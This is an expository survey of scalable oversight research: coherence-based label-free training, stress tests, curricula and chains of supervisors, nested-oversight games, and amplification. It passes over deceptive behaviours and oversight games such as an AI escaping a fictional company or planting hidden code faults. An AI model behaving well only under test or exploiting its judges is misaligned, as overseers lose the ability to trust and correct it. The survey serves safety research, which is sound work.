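Internal coherence maximisation searches for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels by how easily the model can predict each one from all the others, and subtract points for contradictions:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

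Here α sets the balance between the two parts. The paper's example uses four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The first two cannot both be true, nor can the last two. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless gives a high score, because the model rates each label as more likely given the other. Labelling honesty and cheating as more harmless gives a lower score.

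A realistic dataset has far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the method builds one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls over time.
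5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Accepting some bad changes early on stops the search from getting stuck. With the team's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of surviving at the start and about a 1 per cent chance after 2,500 rounds. The developers then train the model on the finished labels. The results were striking:

| Task | Trained on correct or human labels | Coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent search |
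|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to word problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

The human labels in the third row came from ordinary crowdworkers. The last row is the most relevant to scalable oversight, because people got only 60 per cent of those comparisons right. The method brought out an ability in the model that these people lacked, without their help. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average it scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

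The method cannot find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model. To show this, the researchers imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. When the model was asked only which of two poems was better, it did no better than chance at matching this preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence methods work. It uses the original language model as the starting assumption about which sets of labels are plausible. On this account, the whole training pipeline is partly supervised, because the model's earlier training on text determines which labels it treats as fitting together. Errors that are common and consistent in that text could therefore survive.

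*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the method to predict the opinions of different groups of people. The method's labels worked as well as correct ones on all four datasets, and better than labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. On a survey of global opinion, however, predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil.

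Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that good results on the usual tests are easier to get than they seem. When the model compared chat responses, including one randomly labelled example in the prompt brought it within 1 percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled examples. For chat responses and word problems, training on the model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, was almost enough to get good results. Correct labels had a larger advantage when there were many of them. Training on the full sets of correct labels added about 10 points, while the simple label-free methods mostly failed to improve or collapsed.

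Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing coherence maximisation with the original code. On chat responses, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent before the method had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without correct answers to check against would not know when to stop. Other researchers told Shrivastava's team of similar problems. These difficulties make the method look less dependable, but they do not refute the original results, one of which a member of Wen's team replicated with separate code.

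### Three stress tests

The usual tests are also unusually easy for these methods, because truth is the most prominent difference between the statements, about half the statements are true, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested contrast-consistent search and a related probe, as well as an easy-to-hard probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also tested a substitute for coherence maximisation that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels.

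The researchers gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to a word problem, and added a remark that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the tense, most stayed within 2. They suspect that the professor's opinion stands out more to the model than style does.

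Similar failures occurred without any artificial additions. When judging whether political statements were factually correct, every method except one group of combined probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When judging whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except repeated relabelling gave answers that tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. This happened even though the prompts clearly stated what the model should judge.

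**Unbalanced examples.** A developer who wants to catch malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. The team tested the effect of this imbalance using sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a mock piece of malware. They measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe does not use these examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

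Contrast-consistent search should struggle when every training statement is true. Every "yes" version is then right and every "no" version is wrong, so subtracting each version's average should remove the information about truth along with the information about the words. On word problems, the method did get significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but unexpectedly it did as well as usual, or better, when all of them were wrong. It did poorly on the computer commands even with balanced examples. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's own summary, attributes this partly to prominent features such as answer length.

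The researchers mixed mathematical word problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores near the middle. They measured this by the share of the spread in scores that came from the mathematics. The share is 50 per cent if a method scores the two kinds of claim alike, and it approaches 100 per cent if all the political claims get the same middling score. Every method stayed below 60 per cent, including some that ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 per cent of the time. Repeated relabelling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

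The team also tried two remedies. They trained a probe on labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones together, hoping the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. They also combined many probes, in case at least some of them tracked the truth. Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. The tests did not include full fine-tuning or the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used in their weak-to-strong experiments. Mixing mathematics with politics is also not very realistic, since some methods just learned to tell the two subjects apart.

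### The hope as an argument

The case for label-free training as a safety method depends on several premises, which are easier to assess separately:

1. The most natural way to extend helpful, honest and harmless behaviour from easy tasks to hard ones is to behave in the same way on both.
2. Training on easy tasks alone is not enough to achieve this.
3. Reliable labels for hard tasks are too expensive.
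4. Unreliable labels for hard tasks are affordable.
5. Training on the unreliable labels would still produce most of the ability that reliable ones would.
6. However, a model trained to satisfy unreliable labels will most naturally learn to exploit their faults.
7. Label-free training also produces most of the ability that reliable labels would.
8. Label-free training leads the model to the most natural way of extending the task.

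If all this is true, label-free training could make a model capable on hard tasks without teaching it to exploit its judges.

Premises 3 and 4 are plausible for many expert tasks. The evidence on premise 2 is mixed. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that it is false for moderate gaps, and if it is, developers could train on easy tasks instead. Premise 5 held reasonably well on language tasks but poorly on human preferences in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments. Premise 6 is credible when the faults are easy to learn, although there is little direct evidence from human judges. Wen and colleagues' results support premise 7 on ordinary tests with small training sets.

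Premises 1 and 8 are the weakest, because both depend on what "natural" means. If it means whatever stands out most to the model, premise 8 is probably true, but premise 1 fails in cases like the political statements experiment, where party leaning stood out more than accuracy. If it means what the developers intended, premise 1 is true almost by definition, but the same experiment counts against premise 8. The argument works only if both premises hold under the same meaning.

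### Testing a method when nobody knows the answer

All these experiments measured accuracy against an answer key, so somebody had to be able to find the answers. A model could therefore score well by simulating the experts who wrote the key. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out a model's own representation of truth, but their results are equally consistent with the model answering as a well-informed person would.

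A better test hides the answer from the judges but not from the researchers. The blog posts came close to this, because the bloggers had stated their gender and readers usually could not tell it from the posts. The misleading professor is useful for a similar reason, because the true answer differs from the one a trusting person would give. Tests like these can show that a method is unsafe, but a method that passes them may still fail on a real task that contains traps the testers did not think of.

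In the comments on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, a reader worried that developers would apply the smallest fix that passes the latest test. Someone replied that a method would be worth using in some situations if it solved 90 per cent of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and real use. This standard is reasonable, but someone still has to judge how closely the tests resemble the real task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) likewise argues that when AI is used to do safety research, nobody can directly measure its performance on the tasks that are hardest to check, so developers would have to predict how training on tasks that are easier to check will carry over.

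Canavan and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses label-free training to build a detector for AIs that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the detector had learned to look for something else, it would miss these crimes, and so would the people checking it.

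## Can difficulty be raised step by step without losing the supervision?

Training on easy tasks tends to help with slightly harder ones, but it helps less as the gap in difficulty grows. A developer might therefore cover a large gap in small stages, using a curriculum, which is a sequence of tasks ordered by rising difficulty. People grade only the easiest problems, and a model trained on those grades answers slightly harder ones. Its answers become the training labels for the next stage, and each later stage depends in the same way on the one before it.

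Proposals differ in what each stage passes on:

| Version | What a stage passes to the next | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of rising difficulty | Answers, used as labels | Experiments on arithmetic, mazes and mathematics |
| A series of models | A slightly stronger judge | Experiments on chess, language tasks and games |
| A series of reporters | A way to translate a predictor's internal state into human terms | Theory only |
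| Simulated experts | A trusted worker that builds its successor | Theory only |

### One more digit at a time

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues used problems whose difficulty is easy to measure. They trained a small network on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written backwards so that the network needed only a few digits at a time. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. Nobody corrected these answers, yet the network learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

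Multiplication was harder. The network started with numbers of up to five digits, and moving straight to multiplying two six-digit numbers gave poor results. The team then lengthened one number at a time, but after seven rounds accuracy on six-by-six-digit problems was still only 13.7 per cent. Next, they trained five networks from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four produced it. On five-by-six-digit problems, the networks averaged 31 per cent accuracy, but 93 per cent of the answers that passed this filter were correct. With this filter and another that removed suspiciously short answers, the networks eventually multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

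The vote worked because the networks made different mistakes. Without enough filtering, wrong labels made the next round's answers worse, and accuracy eventually collapsed. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". When they deliberately added errors, dropped or slightly altered digits did more harm than random numbers. The network tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

Few real tasks can be made harder in steps as even as adding a digit. The team also knew the correct answers and used them to plan a faster schedule. It added only problems the network could already solve, and reached multiplication of two ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41. A developer working on tasks beyond human ability would not have those answers and would have to guess how much to raise the difficulty.

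### How losses multiply

Suppose each stage keeps 98 per cent of the intended behaviour, measured as the share of situations in which the model still answers honestly. After 20 stages, 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, remains. This assumes that the losses are independent, so each stage loses 2 per cent of whatever is left. Other patterns give very different results:

| Losses over 20 stages | Intended behaviour left |
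|---|---|
| Every stage fails in the same 2% of situations | 98% |
| Losses are independent | 67% |
| Every stage fails in a new 2% of the original situations | 60% |
| The loss rate grows by a tenth per stage, from 2% to 12% | 30% |

The last row resembles an error avalanche. The first row looks best, but the 2 per cent might include every case of tampering with the evidence. To keep 95 per cent after 20 independent stages, each stage would have to keep about 99.7 per cent.

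Smaller steps help only if the loss per step shrinks faster than the step, because the chain then needs more stages. If halving the step also halves the loss, 40 stages at 1 per cent leave 67 per cent, the same as 20 stages at 2 per cent. If it cuts the loss to a quarter, 82 per cent remains. But if each round of training does some damage however small the step, the loss might fall only to 1.5 per cent, leaving 55 per cent.

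Repairs along the way can help more. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts to chains of small language models: some stages only correct errors. If a correcting stage makes fewer errors than have built up since the last correction, the chain can stay reliable at any length, though the correcting stages take extra computation. In the 20-stage example, a check after every five stages that repaired nine-tenths of the damage would leave about 96 per cent, but this only works if something can recognise the damage.

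### When the model writes the questions

A curriculum also needs a supply of harder problems. In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a language model writes mathematics questions and a second copy answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and the first copy earns the most reward when the second's answers are evenly split. Over three rounds the questions became harder, and the labels' accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79 to 69 to 63 per cent. Test scores rose at first and then declined for every size of model, although the decline began later for larger models. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72 to 61 per cent, in VisPlay, a system that learns from images.

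In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. By then only 2 per cent of its majority answers to valid questions were correct.

Part of the trouble was that some questions had no proper answer, for example because a condition was missing. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in round one to 39.5 per cent in round five. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions of medium difficulty, reduced the share further, to 27.6 per cent. The filter selects questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and an invalid question can easily cause disagreement. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) finds that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly by becoming longer, without requiring deeper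 reasoning.

Li and colleagues trained the solver to reject invalid questions and penalised the question-writer for repeating itself. The score then reached 51.9 in round ten, when about 55 per cent of the majority answers were correct. But the examples used to train the solver to recognise invalid questions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Developers training the strongest model available would have no stronger model to supply such examples.

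Other systems use different outside checks. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a model set itself programming tasks and runs the code to check both the tasks and the answers. This limits the method to problems a computer can check. The system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* stays stable with a small amount of human supervision.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) shows that decline is not inevitable, since the accuracy of its self-made labels rose over three rounds while the selected problems became harder. Its system chose problems from an existing pool instead of inventing them, so its questions could not degrade in the same way. However, three rounds is a short test, and R-Zero's scores were still rising at that point.

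### A line of supervisors

A developer can also keep the task fixed and raise the model's ability in stages. In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues had a small model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next. They used two intermediate sizes before the largest model.

Using intermediate models clearly helped on chess puzzles. Accuracy kept rising as the student became much larger than its original supervisor, whereas with a single jump it stopped improving. In preliminary tests, intermediate models helped slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences. These results fit the arithmetic above, because larger jumps had done worse than small ones only in chess, so shorter jumps could avoid a loss only there. The lack of improvement on preferences is discouraging, because that task is the closest to ordinary human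 oversight.

Other experiments with intermediate models also found partial benefits. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), adding an intermediate model lowered a measure of how often the strong model deceived its weak supervisor, perhaps because the intermediate model knew some of what the weak one did not. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the intermediate model when training GPT-4o mini, and found that this partly protected GPT-4o mini from the weak teacher's errors but still damaged it too much.

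How much supervision is lost at each stage may also depend on how similar the models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student and teacher are right about different things. Neighbouring models in a series may share a developer and training data. If they also share blind spots, the next supervisor will miss the same errors as the last one.

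### Nested oversight in four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how likely a whole series of supervisors is to succeed. They treat each stage as a contest between a trusted guard and a stronger model trying to defeat oversight. If the guard wins, the stronger model becomes the trusted guard for the next stage.

Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, measure the models' skill. A guard rated G beats an attacker rated H with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so a guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time. Each model has a general rating and separate ratings for guarding and attacking in each game. The chain succeeds only if the guard wins every stage, so its chance of success is the product of the guard's chances of winning each stage.

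The best number of stages depends on whether guarding is easier than attacking. Suppose the final attacker is 800 general points above the first guard, and each extra general point adds one point to both guarding and attacking skill. The formula then gives:

| Stages | Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability | Guard has no advantage at equal general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
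| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | Less than 0.01% |
| 20 | 9% | Almost zero |

When guarding is easier, a few stages work much better than one, but with too many, the extra chances to fail cancel the benefit. Every extra stage makes the outcome worse if guarding has no advantage.

To find realistic values, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another. They then estimated the chance of success for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game:

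| Game | What the guard must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify a secret killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally falls as the gap in ability widens. Debate looks much better than the other three mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Guards gained more than attackers from extra general ability in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, stronger attackers were more likely to plant a fault that worked, but their working faults were no better hidden.

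These percentages are rough extrapolations. The models tested spanned only 274 points of general ability, less than the 400-point gap in the estimates, and the calculation assumes that skill keeps rising along the same straight lines. The researchers also tested only single contests and did not train a defeated attacker to become the next guard, so the estimates omit anything that might be lost in that training. They acknowledge that dependence between stages could make the errors larger or smaller.

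*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a single stage with newer models. A critic made the weaker judge more accurate in three of five model pairings. In the other two it made no difference, because the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. A long chain could easily contain some stages where the critic doesn't help.

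### Reporters for successively stronger predictors

In the SmartVault problem, the translation must stay honest at every stage. Three prize-winning entries in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. For a simple enough predictor, an honest reporter might be simpler than a simulation of a human judge. Developers would then penalise each new reporter for differing from the last one, instead of for its total complexity.

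Suppose, using invented numbers, that adapting an honest reporter to each new predictor takes 100 bits of new information, while replacing it with a judge simulator takes 2,000. Training that favors the smaller change would then keep the reporter honest at every stage, even if the final honest reporter is far more complicated than a simulator. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest, because each update needed to preserve honesty is small.

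The organisers' counterexample is a predictor that learns a completely different way of representing the world. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A predictor could track every cell or track "gliders", patterns that move across the grid, and there may be no natural halfway point between the two methods. A stronger predictor could give the glider method a tiny weight at first and increase it gradually. Its forecasts would change smoothly, but an honest reporter would need a whole new translation as soon as the predictor started using gliders.

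If that translation takes 10,000 bits, the 2,000-bit simulator becomes the shorter addition. The resulting reporter might answer honestly about whatever the predictor still represents in the old way and simulate a judge's answers about the rest. Smaller steps would not prevent this, because the predictor's representation can change abruptly even when its performance improves gradually. The counterexample assumes that the predictor contains no translation between its two methods that an honest reporter could reuse. Nobody has shown how often real networks change in this way.

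### Simulated experts

Another version starts with an AI that imitates a trusted expert doing three months of work. Many copies of it work together to build and check an imitation of the same expert working for six months, which then helps to build a twelve-month version. The chain needs few stages because the working time doubles at each one. Twelve doublings turn three months into 1,024 years. If each doubling kept 98 per cent of the intended behaviour, about 78 per cent would remain after all twelve.

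The researcher who sketched this plan in an online discussion did not expect that people could restrain the later simulations. People would have to make the first one trustworthy, and each generation would then try to make the next one trustworthy too. Since the simulations would know that errors can accumulate, they could watch for errors, correct them, and keep a varied population that was unlikely to all fail in the same way.

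One critic objected that ten people working for three months cannot always do what one person could do in two and a half years. Some reasoning has to be done in sequence, and the notes one worker hands to the next leave out much of what the first worker had in mind. Workers who are each safe individually may also behave unsafely as a group.

A more basic objection is that the first-stage AI, which can imitate a top expert, might already behave well only during testing. If developers notice signs of this and train against them, they may remove the signs without removing the behaviour. Another participant suggested using the detector only to choose between training methods, since repeatedly selecting on a measure usually corrupts it less than training on it directly. Critics replied that developers would still struggle to tell a real improvement from a hidden problem. The plan's author agreed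 that preventing such deception was most of the work left for people, and expected real AI developers to find more efficient methods than this chain.

Training a model to extrapolate from increasingly careful human judgements would avoid the need to build each simulation, but the model might still imitate a judge who misses some tampering. The Alignment Research Center doubted that labelling each judgement with its level of care would solve this. If asked for a level of care that no real person could reach, the model might answer poorly, because its training contained no examples at that level.

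### Nobody above to check

A sudden jump in ability is most dangerous when it happens beyond the stages people can check. If a model learns between stages nine and ten to hide faults in code, the judge at stage nine has never had to find faults of that kind. Tests from earlier stages might not reveal the change, because the new model can still pass them.

Adding more judges does not solve this if each sees only the previous judge's verdict. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that later judges then cannot recover information that the first judge failed to pass on. The proof does not apply when later judges can also inspect other evidence, such as a record of the documents a model retrieved. Later judges therefore need their own access to evidence and must be able to understand it.

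At every stage, developers could include some tasks whose results anyone can observe, such as whether a program runs or a forecast comes true. A drop in performance on these tasks would be a reason to stop before training the next model. Good performance would be weaker evidence, because a model might behave well only on tasks whose results people can see.

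## How does amplification extend a judge's reach?

A judge who cannot answer a hard question alone may still be able to split it into parts, give the parts to AI helpers and combine their answers. Amplification trains a model on the answers this assisted judge reaches. The improved model then becomes the helper, so the judge can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The same person, or a model imitating that person, splits the questions and combines the answers in every round, whereas in a chain of supervisors each model hands supervision over to the next.

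### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, introduced iterated amplification as four processes that run side by side:

1. A person receives a question, asks the current model a fixed number of subquestions one after another, and uses the replies to write an answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines replies.
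3. This imitator takes the person's place and, with the main model's help, answers many more questions.
4. The main model trains to give the same answers directly, without asking subquestions.

In one example, 64 lockers each contain a slip of paper with another locker's number on it. The question is where someone ends up after following the slips for four steps from locker 5. The slips lead to 12, then 40, 7 and 31.

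In the first round the model's outputs are random, so the person ignores them and answers only two-step questions, by opening two lockers. Two steps from locker 5 lead to locker 40. After training on many of these answers, the model can give the two-step answer for any locker. In the second round the person takes the four-step question and asks the model where two steps from 5 lead. The person gets 40, asks where two steps from 40 lead, and gets 31, which is the answer. The model then trains to give four-step answers directly. By the fifth round it can follow 32 steps, although the person has only opened two lockers or asked the model two questions each time.

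This puzzle is a version of one of the five tasks in the 2018 experiments, which also included finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-written program stood in for the person. The program had to provide between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification solved the tasks with slightly more training steps than ordinary training and about twice the computation per question. These results show that the loop can be stable and efficient, but not that people can split real questions.

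As a more realistic example, Christiano and colleagues described a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh a cheaper system against one that serves more people, and the model is supposed to learn these values as it learns the task.

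Amplification still lets a model simulate its judge, but tries to make the judge more accurate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a person answering questions with M's help. The hope is that an assisted judge makes so few mistakes that predicting the judge's answers is the same as telling the truth. If the copies of M helping the person all make the same mistake and the person doesn't notice, the assisted answers will contain that mistake and M will be trained to repeat it.

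### Help with evaluation

Often a judge only needs to grade an answer, not produce one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) bases recursive reward modelling on this difference. Developers train a first agent on a task that people can grade unaided. That agent then helps people grade a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them grade a third, and so on.

Leike and colleagues gave the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers by grading their work. Because the writer learns from grades instead of imitating the assisted judge, it could come to write better than the judge and the helpers together. But training can also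 reward it for exploiting whatever they overlook. If no helper checks whether the plot makes sense, training may produce a well-written novel with a senseless plot. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for anything the proposal leaves out. They left open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the next agent.

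Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a closely related scheme in which people judge critiques, and then critiques of critiques. When other people had written all the material, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66 per cent for people solving the problems themselves to 83, 91 and 94 per cent at successive levels. Some of this gain came from extra effort, since a vote among seven independent solvers, which takes about as much work as the last level, scored 86 per cent.

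The results were less clear when an AI wrote the material. These are the figures for harder mathematics problems, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| What the person saw | Person's accuracy | Accuracy of the AI's latest work |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 44% | – |
| Two AI solutions | 69% | 63% |
| Two AI critiques as well | 70% | 62% |
| Two critiques of those critiques as well | 66% | 64% |

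People did better than the AI whose work they were reviewing, but nearly all the benefit came from the first level, and they did slightly worse with the third. That drop is small enough to be chance, although it also appeared with a smaller model in both mathematics and English.

### Summarising books

In the first large test on a realistic task, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until one remained. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They never had to read the whole book, and reading it would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

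To evaluate the result, the team paid people to read 40 popular new books and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 on more than 15 per cent, but on average its summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Complete summaries also scored lower than the work at any single level, because they contained the mistakes of every level below. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

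Splitting the text caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater at the next level up would have missed the error, because raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which at that level was already a summary. Resentment that builds through dozens of small details is even harder to catch, since each detail may be too minor to include in any chapter's summary.

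### Tests since 2025

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried splitting with much stronger models. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine parts and answered them, passing a part to a person when its confidence was below 80 per cent. It then combined the answers. Compared with unaided people, accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
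|---|---|
| Long stories | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 |
| Fact-finding | +10 |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

The team tried this only on the questions where the model was least confident, usually a tenth of each set, so the science result comes from at most 15 questions. The raters were also not specialists. Even the large gain on stories is weak evidence for amplification, because the model passed only 0.5 per cent of those parts to people and effectively answered the questions itself.

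The failure on deception is more informative. Given a conversation in which an AI offered gardening advice, GPT-5-mini produced subquestions about gardening. None were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the people who answered them never considered deception, the subject of the test.

In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) told the assisting model, Gemini, to explain how each part served the purpose of the question. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight. The most common answer among three people was correct 62.5 per cent of the time without help and 64.5 per cent with delegation. On the questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy was 36.2 per cent without help and 21.8 per cent with it. Unaided people could have corrected Gemini on about 13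 per cent of all the questions, and assisted people on about 8 per cent.

The study did not isolate the effect of delegation, so something else may explain part of the difference between conditions. The pattern is still a problem for amplification, which can correct a model's mistakes only if the assisted judge disagrees with the model when it is wrong. One likely cause is that people had little left to do except review the model's answers, since it had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts on questions about different cultures.

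Splitting up the task does not reliably help AI judges either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines model judges that declare a claim true or false when the evidence conflicts. Having four judges list the evidence on each side before deciding corrected between 42 and 55 per cent of these errors. One judge made 17 fewer such errors but wrongly reported a conflict in 11 new cases, which suggests that it had mainly become more willing to report conflicts.

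### Tasks that resist splitting, and errors that add up

*Pride and Prejudice* and the gardening conversation both support the objection that some questions lose their meaning when broken into pieces. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide between tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which compared teams of AI agents with single agents that had the same computing budget. One kind of team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which separates easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse on a planning game where each step depends on the last. The experiments measured the agents' performance but didn't test how well anyone could supervise them.

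Christiano and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, their answers are still worth training on. The copies can work in sequence, and the trained model can treat the problem as a whole, since the split is used only to produce training data. This answers the complaint that splitting is wasteful, but it doesn't address cases where splitting makes answers worse, as it did in the planning game. For questions that are hard to split, Yin and colleagues propose using specialists who each rule out an answer in their own field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that even correct parts can add up to a wrong conclusion if their uncertainties are correlated.

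Errors also accumulate, as they do over the stages of a curriculum. Splitting a question into three parts, then splitting each part the same way twice more, produces 27 leaf questions, which are answered directly. A mistake in any of them can spoil the final answer. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose members didn't check one another's work amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams in which a central agent checked the work.

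The best reply so far comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs and more than a million moves. For each move, it kept asking a language model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability p and a single wrong move has the rest, the right one wins with probability:

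1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each move is correct with probability p = 0.99 and there is no voting, completing a million moves without an error is practically impossible. Requiring the chosen move to lead by three votes raises the chance to about 34 per cent, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99 per cent.

Like majority voting, this works only when the right answer is the most likely one, so it removes random errors from a tree of questions but not systematic ones. The researchers also knew in advance how to split the puzzle into moves.

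### Knowledge that no tree could work out

A model trained on millions of examples may have learned things that nobody can work out by reasoning about one question. For example, a predictor trained on years of SmartVault footage might detect a pattern that comes before a theft. A tree of assisted people could find the pattern by searching all the footage, but doing this for every such question would take an impractical amount of work.

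Imitative generalisation is an attempt to give people this knowledge. Christiano first described it as "learning the prior". According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thought that neural networks start from the wrong prior, meaning that their initial sense of what is plausible fails to capture human beliefs. People therefore judge a body of background knowledge, called z, instead of judging the model's answers. A computer searches for the z that maximises:

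log P(z) + sum over known cases of log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability people assign to the recorded answer y in case x if they accept z. People can't assess millions of candidates for z by hand, so models learn to imitate both human judgements. People then use the best z to answer new questions, and a final model learns to imitate those answers.

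Suppose the task is to name dog breeds, and every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be standing on snow. With invented numbers for 50 husky photographs, and assuming the candidates do equally well on other breeds, the scores might be:

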